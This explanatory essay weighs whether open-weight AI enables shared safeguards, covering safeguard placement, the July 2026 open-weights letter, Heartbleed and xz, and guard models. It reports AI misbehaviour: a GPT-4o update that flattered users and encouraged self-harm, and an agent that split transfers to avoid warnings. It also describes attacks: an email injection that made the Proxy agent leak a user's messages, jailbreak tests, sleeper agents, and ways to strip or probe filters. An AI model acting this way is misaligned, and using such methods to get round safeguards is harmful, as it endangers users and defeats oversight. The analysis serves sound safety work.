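# Open-source frontier AI as a basis for shared safeguards, and its limits

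## What can be shared, and where safeguards sit

Open-source frontier AI means publishing highly capable AI models, and the software around them, so that anyone can download, study and change them. The frontier is the highest capability that AI models have reached at a given time. Several Chinese companies near the frontier, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish their models. Anthropic keeps its Claude models on a system it controls. OpenAI does the same with its strongest models but has also published two others under the name gpt-oss.

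Developers disagree about whether publishing AI models improves safety. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that open models help people find and fix flaws. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that such models make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

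A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. A shared safeguard is one that several developers use and can inspect, rather than each building its own. How much publication helps or hurts depends on which parts of a system a developer releases and where each safeguard sits.

### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large model has billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent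 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Fine-tuning gives a model its specialities and much of its behaviour, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training, so people who could never have built a model can still change one if they have the weights. But running and fine-tuning the largest published models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

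Most users reach a model through a company's chat page or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the company decides how to process each request and response. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

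A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine or on rented servers, and the developer has no part in how it is used. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control your dealings with it while others let you take it home.

### Open-weight and open-source

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, although companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, but usually not its training data or training code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model more exactly as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process), a full description of the architecture, and enough code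 to run the model on any input.

Open-source AI is a stricter category. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, sets out four freedoms in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights and other settings, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

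The data requirement is a compromise. A developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but it must describe them and list where to obtain any training data that are public or for sale. The Initiative defends this in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* by citing the legal and ethical difficulties of sharing data. According to OSPO Alliance (2025), OLMo, a model family from the research institute Ai2, meets the definition, but Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral do not. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* found that the definition had failed to gain support, and judged that measuring openness component by component was probably better.

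The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, has a scheme for classifying open models, the Model Openness Framework. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, distinguish completeness, which depends on which components the developer releases, from openness, which depends on the licence on each one. People tend to blur the two when they call a model "open". LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) lists 17 components and sorts them into three classes, each including everything in the one before.

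| Class | What the developer releases | What a user can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, descriptions of the model and its data | Run, change, fine-tune and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the training, running and evaluation code, evaluation data and supporting software | Understand the training process and check benchmark claims |
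| I, Open Science | Also a research paper, the training datasets, data-processing code and weights from intermediate stages | Audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one |

The Initiative's definition is a pass-or-fail test, and the Linux Foundation's scheme grades only completeness, so Tse and colleagues are not quite right to describe both as treating openness as a spectrum. In the Linux Foundation's scheme, a component under a restrictive licence does not count at all. For example, the makers of BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, released its weights, data and code, but White and colleagues class it as "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it.

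A model whose licence forbids harmful uses does not qualify as open source, because open source requires the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Giving up such clauses may cause little loss of safety, since they are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

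Class III is already enough for fine-tuning, and the higher classes mostly add the means to understand, check and rebuild the model. A developer who publishes only weights therefore gives away nearly all the control that matters for misuse, while withholding much of what an outside safety researcher would want, such as a record of the training data.

### Two meanings of "framework"

An open framework here means openly licensed material that other developers build on. It may be a model family, an evaluation suite, an agent harness (software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps) or a guard model (a separate model that labels requests or answers against a safety policy). One example is NOOA, which Nvidia has released for general use. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes it as an open-source framework that makes AI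 agents easier to test, trace and audit.

Companies also call their written safety policies "frameworks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets out levels of dangerous capability and the protections required at each level. A rival can copy the rules in such a policy, but the policy contains no software to install.

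### Three places for a safeguard

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to suppress particular knowledge afterwards. Every copy of the model has these safeguards, at least until someone changes the weights.

External safeguards operate outside the model. They include filters on requests and answers, monitors that watch an agent's reasoning or actions, identity checks and account bans. Because these safeguards are separate from the model, a developer can release the same model with different ones. For example, Anthropic (2026) presents Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional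 safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

The last group of safeguards operates outside the AI system. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers publish models and code, can take down versions modified for harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Software maintainers can patch a flaw before an attacker uses it. These measures don't depend on which model the attacker has, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against harms that involve AI.

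### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help producing a dangerous pathogen. The request comes from an account, which the company can act on. A classifier, a smaller AI system that only looks for such requests, checks the text. On Fable 5, flagged requests go to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If the classifier misses the request, the model may still refuse it.

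No single layer of safeguards is reliable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from tests that used jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other layers to catch, so OpenAI adds classifiers and after-the-fact detection, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The company behind a hosted model can also act after a failure. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

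If the same person sends the same words to a downloaded copy, there is no account or company in between. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but note that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off. The only safeguards then left in the system are those the developer trained into the weights, which the user can also alter.

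| Safeguard | Place | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge, trained refusal | In the weights | Present | Present at download; the user can try to undo it |
| Filters and classifiers | Around the model | Present if the company runs them | Present only if the user keeps them on |
| Misuse monitoring, account bans | Around the model | Present if the company runs them | Absent |
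| Repair or withdrawal of the model | Around the model | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only users who choose to update |
| Takedown by a hosting site | In the world | Not relevant | Hinders new downloads; existing copies remain |
| DNA-order checks, patched software | In the world | Present where others have adopted them | The same |

Developers can repair a closed model after release more easily than an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

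A middle route is for a business to host an open-weight model and sell access to it, with its own filters and account checks. Those protections apply only while customers use the service, since a customer who is refused can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

### Tools, findings and weights

A laboratory could open its safety tools (guard models, test suites and monitoring software), its safety findings (test results, known weaknesses and incident records) or the weights of the capable model itself. It can open any one of these and keep the others closed. Anthropic and OpenAI already separate software from weights in this way. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced that both had contributed agent software to a new shared foundation, Anthropic its Model Context Protocol and OpenAI its AGENTS.md format. Neither contribution included the weights of a frontier model. These contributions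 are not safety tools, but a laboratory could share a safety tool in the same way.

A closed laboratory can publish the weights of a guard model, a filter that other developers can inspect and run, without releasing the weights of its frontier model. The laboratory's findings also remain closed, so outsiders can measure how the guard performs on their own systems but not how often harmful requests get through on the laboratory's. Publishing the filter may also help attackers, who can study it at leisure without a company watching.

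Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced models with open weights but no public assessment against its own safety framework, which contained no commitment to publish one. Outsiders can partly fill such a gap by testing the weights themselves, as independent researchers did with DeepSeek's R1 model, but only after a release that nobody can reverse. OpenAI published its findings on Astra and kept the weights, so readers have the refusal rates but cannot rerun the tests on a copy of their own.

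OLMo comes close to publishing everything. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists it as fully open source, with its whole pipeline released. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on their openness, contrasts it with Llama, where little is open beyond the weights. A researcher who suspects that OLMo learned something dangerous can search the training data for the source. But full openness in this sense doesn't guarantee safety tools or safety findings. The 17 components in the Linux Foundation's scheme include evaluation results, but the developer chooses what to evaluate, and no component is a guard model or a required safety test. A model could reach the top class with thoroughly documented mathematics scores and no published test of whether it helps people do harm.

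## The argument that openness makes common safeguards possible

Supporters of open models argue that publication lets many developers build on the same safeguards and make them better than any one developer could alone. Much of the case comes from two documents. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the open letter that technology companies signed in July. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024.

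Neither document sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs five premises:

1. Safeguards cost a lot to build and little to reuse.
2. The more people inspect a system, the more flaws they find and fix.
3. Developers will adopt safeguards that others share.
4. A safeguard made for one system works on others.
5. A safeguard can be public and still work.

The letter's signatories base their case mostly on public inspection. They write that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". François and colleagues say more about cost and adoption, describing developers who build the same tools several times over and calling for safety measures that are easier to install. Hardly anyone defends the premise that safeguards transfer between systems,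 although any plan for common safeguards depends on it.

Only the inspection premise requires open weights, and only when the inspection is of the capable model itself. A company could satisfy the other four premises by publishing its filters while keeping its model closed.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The letter is dated 24 July 2026 and has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. More companies joined later. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counted 35 a week afterwards, and CBS News reported more than 70. Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who don't depend on one supplier. The signatories make their safety case in two paragraphs. They admit that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace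 or reverse. But they argue that closed models aren't safe by default either, since outsiders may be unable to detect a breach or a failure, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on 27 July. Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He rejected their claims, as he understood them, that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. He also wrote that open-weight models are very difficult to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently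 capable models, open and closed, to determine how risky they are.

The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They never wrote "necessarily", so Amodei was denying a stronger claim than they had made. The signatories also had in mind developing a safeguard, while Amodei's complaint was mostly about keeping one in place. Both could be right, because open weights might help researchers design a better safeguard while letting any user remove it.

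Neither side offered much evidence about how safeguards are developed. The letter names no safeguard that exists because a developer released weights. Amodei's one worked example, about pandemic viruses, concerns attackers and defenders. He also mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training that might make open-weight models safer, which fits poorly with the idea that openness holds safeguards back.

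Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run other companies' models, and Anthropic sells access to its own. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. He finds it telling that people pressed safety arguments hardest as models became cheap. That may be a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't affect whether their premises are true.

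### What sharing saves, and who pays for it

François and colleagues give the best support for the cost premise. AI safety tools overlap and often don't work together, which makes development slower and more expensive. The burden is greatest for developers who use open models, because most closed models sold through an API already include some filters.

Reuse has drawbacks too. A filter adds delay, takes up memory, and may need retraining when users start sending different kinds of text. François and colleagues also found no open, standard way to evaluate filters across languages and types of content, so each developer has to run time-consuming tests of its own.

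In a hypothetical example, ten developers each need a filter that costs $5 million to build. Building them separately would cost $50 million. If one developer built a filter and published it, and all ten spent $0.5 million each fitting it to their own systems, the total would be $5 million + (10 × $0.5 million) = $10 million, a saving of $40 million.

Yet each developer may still prefer to wait. Suppose that having a filter is worth $8 million to each of them. One developer's choices then look like this:

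| What the developer does | Pays ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and another developer publishes a filter | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Splits the cost of a shared filter equally with the other nine | 1 | 7 |
| Builds a filter and keeps it private | 5 | 3 |
| Builds a filter and publishes it | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Waits, and nobody publishes a filter | 0 | 0 |

A developer does best by letting someone else pay for the filter, which economists call free riding. Publishing a filter pays less than building the same one privately. If every developer waits, nobody has a filter, and if they all give up waiting and build their own, the total returns to $50 million. The problem is worse when the filter is worth less to each developer. If it were worth $3 million to each, nobody would build one alone, even though a $10 million filter would be worth $30 million to the ten together.

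Splitting the cost solves this in principle, but each developer would still rather let the other nine sign the agreement and pay. Companies do publish safety tools, though, partly for reasons the example leaves out. A publisher may gain a good reputation, free improvements from outsiders, or influence over the formats everyone else uses. A chip maker may benefit whenever more people can run models safely. These motives lead companies to favour tools that bring credit or customers, which aren't always the ones that prevent the most harm.

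### Many eyes, Heartbleed and xz

The inspection premise comes from open-source software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* accepts part of this, because ten employees of one company are unlikely to review code as well as the whole world could. According to a commentary from Microsoft, which sells closed software but also signed the July letter, Raymond's claim is probably true if qualified people inspect every part of the code to find and fix security flaws.

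Nobody met that condition in the case of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. At the end of 2011, one of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed and added a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

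The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but two years passed before Neel Mehta, a Google engineer, found the flaw. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently within two weeks. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that by then the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, and at least 44 of the top 100 sites. The range is wide because many sites installed the fix before the researchers could scan them. Netcraft, which surveys web servers, separately found that 17.5% of encrypted sites were exposed.

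Few people had been looking. A handful of volunteers, only one of them full time, maintained OpenSSL, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the world's richest companies used the library but left its upkeep to others, like the developers who wait in the example above. The industry set up a multimillion-dollar fund, run by the Linux Foundation, to support OpenSSL and similar projects, but only after the disclosure.

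On the other hand, both finders worked outside the project and didn't need its permission to look. Durumeric and colleagues found that every vulnerable site in the top 500 had installed the repair within 48 hours of its release. But attackers could also learn where to look from the same announcement. In network records from four locations, the researchers saw no attacks before the disclosure and attempts from almost 700 sources after it, beginning in less than a day.

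The xz backdoor of 2024 was a deliberate attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's maintainer, while accounts that were probably fake pressed him to share control. In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines.

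Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were using too much computing power. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a login attempt took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz. One part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release files, so anyone reading the public repository would not have seen it. Jia Tan had disguised the rest as test data.

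Openness helped Freund trace the fault, and Linux distributors went back to a clean version within hours, before the compromised ones had spread widely. But the discovery began with a slow login, not routine code review. Openness also let the attacker in, since the project accepted help from a stranger. Together, the two cases support a weaker premise than Raymond's: openness lets outsiders find flaws, but whether they find them soon enough depends on who has the skill, the time and a reason to look.

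### Inspecting and repairing a model

Models are harder to inspect than code because nobody can read billions of weights and work out what they do, as a skilled reader can with a line of source code. Inspectors therefore mostly test how the model behaves, and they may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Someone who downloads weights is also in the position of the xz users, whose release file didn't match the public code. François and colleagues warn that poor records of where a model's training material came from have already made new kinds of attack possible, such as poisoned training data and "sleeper agents" (models with hidden harmful behaviour).

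Open weights allow some inspection that an API usually doesn't. François and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, published tools that break the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into parts that are easier to interpret. They also note that some closed services return a verdict without the probability behind it, so outsiders can't calculate standard measures of a filter's accuracy. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that auditors with the weights can look for concealed failures before anyone deploys a model. A closed laboratory could give auditors similar access, but it would choose the auditors.

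Developers can't fix a model the way they fix software. The OpenSSL project fixed Heartbleed by adding a check that discards any message shorter than its stated length. To correct harmful behaviour in a model, the developer has to train it further and publish a new version, because no single line of code produces the behaviour. Every copy of the old version stays as it was.

Old copies of software also persist. About 3% of encrypted sites in the top million still had the Heartbleed flaw almost two months after the patch came out, and a search in July 2019 found 91,063 vulnerable devices. But the people running those machines had good reason to want the patch, because the flaw put their own passwords and customers at risk. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, patching rose by 47%. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has a reason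 to keep the old version when a safer one comes out, because the flaw makes the model useful to them.

So inspecting an open model can protect people who want protection. They can switch to the corrected version, and the developer can avoid the same mistake in the next model. Shared filters and monitors are closer to ordinary software, since the people who run them generally want them to work and will install fixes. The signatories' comparison with open-source software therefore fits safety tools much better than model weights.

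### Adoption and fit

Krikorian reports that 79% of developers build with open models. This is only weak evidence that they share safeguards, because a developer can use a model without its safety filter.

François and colleagues give an example from early 2025. AI agents that browse the web can come across text in which an attacker has planted instructions, and several developers had already published classifiers for detecting it. Anthropic and OpenAI built defences into their agents, but a smaller company, Convergence, released an agent called Proxy with none. Sayash Kapoor, one of François's co-authors, found that a single email could make Proxy summarise all of a user's messages and send them to an attacker.

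François and colleagues identified bigger obstacles to adoption than price. Developers lacked guidance on which filter to choose and how to set it up. They also wanted to adjust a filter's strictness, write their own policies and see why it had blocked something. Public datasets for training and testing safeguards categorise harms differently, so anyone who combines two of them may have to pay for relabelling. Where regulation is unsettled, developers often install safeguards mainly to protect their reputation, so those with no reputation to lose may not install any.

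A malicious developer will not adopt a safeguard, however easy it is to install. Krikorian points out that one person can build a nurse-advice line and another a scam-call operation from the same open model, and that the software around the model makes the difference. He concludes that developers should keep that software open, but his example equally implies that the scammer will write software without safeguards. François and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They concentrated on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill, and left deliberate attacks by "motivated, experienced adversaries" largely out of scope, because in their view casual abuse, careless deployment and well-meant mistakes account for many of today's most pressing risks.

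The premise that a safeguard for one system works on others is the weakest of the five. François and colleagues found that most filters are static and may not adapt well to new uses. Some developers train a filter on plain text and then apply it to conversations, and the fixed list of harms it learned may not match the rules of the product it protects. Of the 20 filters and related tools that François and colleagues compared, 13 worked only in English and only one could handle images.

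Filters can also make more errors for some groups or languages than for others. Early versions of Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words appeared often in abusive training examples. Later tests suggested that the service blocked more content in German than in other languages. A developer who adopted the service without testing it would have adopted these errors too.

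Agents make safeguards even harder to transfer, because a chatbot filter that reads one message at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that is allowed to check balances, prepare payments and schedule them. Each action looks harmless, but together they could move $30,000 in three night-time transfers, each just small enough to avoid a warning.

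Developers can still share safeguards. Google researchers have developed a way to adapt a general model into a custom filter using only a few hundred examples. Many participants at the San Francisco meeting wanted safeguards that communities could adjust to their own language and culture, rather than one filter for everyone. A realistic form of the premise is that developers share a base and adapt it locally. The saving then depends on the cost of adapting it. If that cost were $4.5 million per developer, instead of the $0.5 million in the example, sharing would save nothing.

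### Public safeguards and the missing key

Publishing a safeguard raises the concern that attackers can study it too. Cryptographers had the same concern about ciphers and decided in favour of publication. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should be safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon summarised the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

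The key is a string of numbers or letters that the cipher uses to scramble and unscramble a message. Everyone can use the same published cipher because each user has a different key. A key of 128 binary digits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is far too many for an attacker who knows the cipher to try. A leaked key is easy to replace and doesn't expose anyone else's messages. Experts can also search the cipher for mistakes without weakening anyone's protection.

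A published filter has no obvious equivalent of a secret key. Whatever gets past an attacker's own copy is likely to get past a service that runs the same filter. The service could keep some details secret, such as the score at which it blocks a request or the extra examples it used in training. But these are weak keys, because an attacker may be able to estimate the blocking score by watching what gets through, and two filters built from the same published base are likely to share many blind spots.

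Limiting the number of attempts does more. A bank card's PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but it protects the account because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses. A company that bans accounts after repeated blocked requests can get similar protection from an imperfect filter, and it can publish the filter while keeping its account records and banning rules private. A downloaded copy lacks this protection because nobody counts the user's attempts.

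Tools for finding known images of child abuse come closer to Kerckhoffs's arrangement. The software turns each image into a short code and compares it with a database of codes from known illegal images. At least one such algorithm is open source, but access to the databases requires permission. The database acts somewhat like a key, because the public method is of little use without it. François and colleagues note that these tools miss images nobody has catalogued, including newly generated ones.

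A refusal trained into an open-weight model has no secret that works like a cryptographic key. Kerckhoffs was thinking of an enemy who intercepts a message between two other people, whereas someone misusing a downloaded model runs it themselves. They already have the weights that produce the refusal, so publishing the training method reveals little more to them.

A closed model's weights are something like a cipher key, but they make a poor one because they are the same for every customer and a developer can't replace leaked weights as quickly as a leaked key. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore counts against any closed laboratory that relies on its filters or weights staying secret forever, which supports the signatories' warning about breaches. It doesn't follow that publishing either is harmless. François and colleagues quote a more modest argument from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency,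 that opening security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who in many cases would get the tools anyway. This is a reasonable case for publishing a filter, provided its users don't depend on it alone.

### When a shared safeguard fails

Developers who share a safeguard also share its failures. In a second invented example, ten developers each run their own safeguard, and each safeguard has a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Alternatively, all ten use one shared safeguard with the same probability of failing.

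The expected number of failures is the same. Ten separate safeguards give 10 × 0.1 = 1. The shared one gives ten failures with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.9, which again averages 1. The other chances are very different:

| | Ten separate safeguards | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one developer is unprotected | 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65% | 10% |
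| Chance that all ten are unprotected | 0.1<sup>10</sup> = 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Whether shared or separate safeguards are better depends on the harm. If an attacker needs only one system that will help, ten separate safeguards are worse, because the attacker can try each until one fails. The shared safeguard is much worse if the danger is that hospitals, banks and government offices all lose their protection on the same day. Inspection could make it more reliable, but it would have to improve enormously to match separate safeguards against that danger. If its failure probability fell to 0.02, the expected number of failures would drop to 0.2, but total failure would still be 200 million times more likely than with separate safeguards.

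The example exaggerates the benefit of building separately, since real safeguards don't fail independently. Developers use similar data and methods, and often the same base model. One filter in the comparison by François and colleagues, Nvidia's Aegis, is a version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. They also list a safety benchmark that uses Llama Guard to judge other models' answers. A developer who used Llama Guard as a filter and then relied on that benchmark could miss the same harmful answers twice.

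A flaw in a safeguard that ten companies use is worth more to an attacker than a flaw in one company's own, so more people will search for it. But a single repair can also fix it for all ten. An open filter that everybody adopted would be a single point of failure, which is the same objection the signatories of the Nvidia letter raise against a few closed models.

Heartbleed suggests how developers could share work on safeguards without all having the same flaws. The bug was in OpenSSL's code, not in the encryption protocol, the shared rules that the code follows. Libraries that followed those rules with their own code, including Mozilla's and Microsoft's, were unaffected. The security researcher David Wheeler later argued that thorough testing with invalid messages would have been the most efficient way to prevent the bug, and that one general test suite could serve every library that uses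 the protocol. AI developers could likewise share tests and incident reports while keeping several independently built filters in use. Paying for the extra filters would use up part of the $40 million saving from the first example.

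## Shared safeguards in use and how they work

Developers already share several kinds of safeguard. Guard models label requests and answers, and test suites measure how a model behaves. Other open tools limit what an agent can do or help platform moderators deal with abuse. Meta, Google and OpenAI funded some of this work, and the British government funded one of the main test suites, so free riding has not stopped useful tools from appearing.

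### Guard models with a list of harms

Meta released the weights of its guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023. A developer's software sends the model a numbered list of harm categories, a conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories that apply. The developer's software can then block the message or pass it to a person.

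*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer counts as criminal planning. The moderation tools available at the time did not separate the task of checking users' messages from that of checking the assistant's replies.

The standard list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers, and the researchers trained the model on three-quarters of them. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts and self-harm for only 89, so the model had far fewer examples of self-harm to learn from.

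Developers can replace the list with their own categories, ideally with a few examples of each, without retraining the model. In the training data, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and relabeled the example "safe", which taught the model to judge only by the categories it is given. A developer who leaves self-harm off the list should expect no warnings about it.

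Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, comes in three sizes and also covers six types of harm. It takes one rule at a time and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text breaks it. *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives a formula for turning that answer into a score between 0 and 1. If p<sub>Yes</sub> and p<sub>No</sub> are the probabilities that the model gives to the two words, then

score = (p<sub>Yes</sub><sup>1/T</sup> + α) / (p<sub>Yes</sub><sup>1/T</sup> + p<sub>No</sub><sup>1/T</sup> + 2α)

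In Google's tests, T was 1 and α was 0, so the score was p<sub>Yes</sub> / (p<sub>Yes</sub> + p<sub>No</sub>). With probabilities of 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.6 for "No", the score is 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33. A larger α moves every score closer to 0.5, which indicates less certainty. The developer chooses the score at which to block. A homework app for children might block at 0.2, and a site for crime writers at 0.8.

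Researchers often grade guard models by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard catches). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so both must be high for a guard to score well. *ShieldGemma* lists results for an older OpenAI moderation service, which scored 0.79 on OpenAI's own test set but 0.25 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot. The drop was smaller for ShieldGemma's middle-sized version, which scored 0.82 and 0.69. Part of each drop may come from the two test sets defining harm differently, but a developer whose rules differ from the guard's would have the same problem.

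### Guard models that read a policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that applies a policy written by the developer using it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with a traditional classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules behind the labels. Developers have to retrain a traditional classifier to change those rules, but they can change the rules gpt-oss-safeguard applies by editing the policy.

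Suppose a gaming forum wants to remove posts that help players cheat. Its staff write a policy that defines cheating and gives examples of allowed and forbidden posts. The forum's software sends the policy and a post to the model, which writes out its reasoning and then labels the post. If the label looks wrong, staff can read the reasoning and reword the policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so staff shouldn't trust it completely.

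OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard with four other models on three tests. One of the four is Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and had to label a text under all of them, and a single wrong label made the whole answer wrong. The other two tests were ToxicChat and a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022.

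| Model | All policies correct | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% understates how accurate the model is on each policy. If each test used five policies, and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. The extra training clearly helped, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than the gpt-oss model it was built from. It beat GPT-5 by only about three points, and GPT-5 did slightly better on ToxicChat. OpenAI also kept the most accurate tool for itself. Outsiders can't repeat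 the multi-policy test because it is internal.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content. OpenAI recommends the model when a harm is new or changing, examples are scarce, the judgement is too subtle for a small classifier, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

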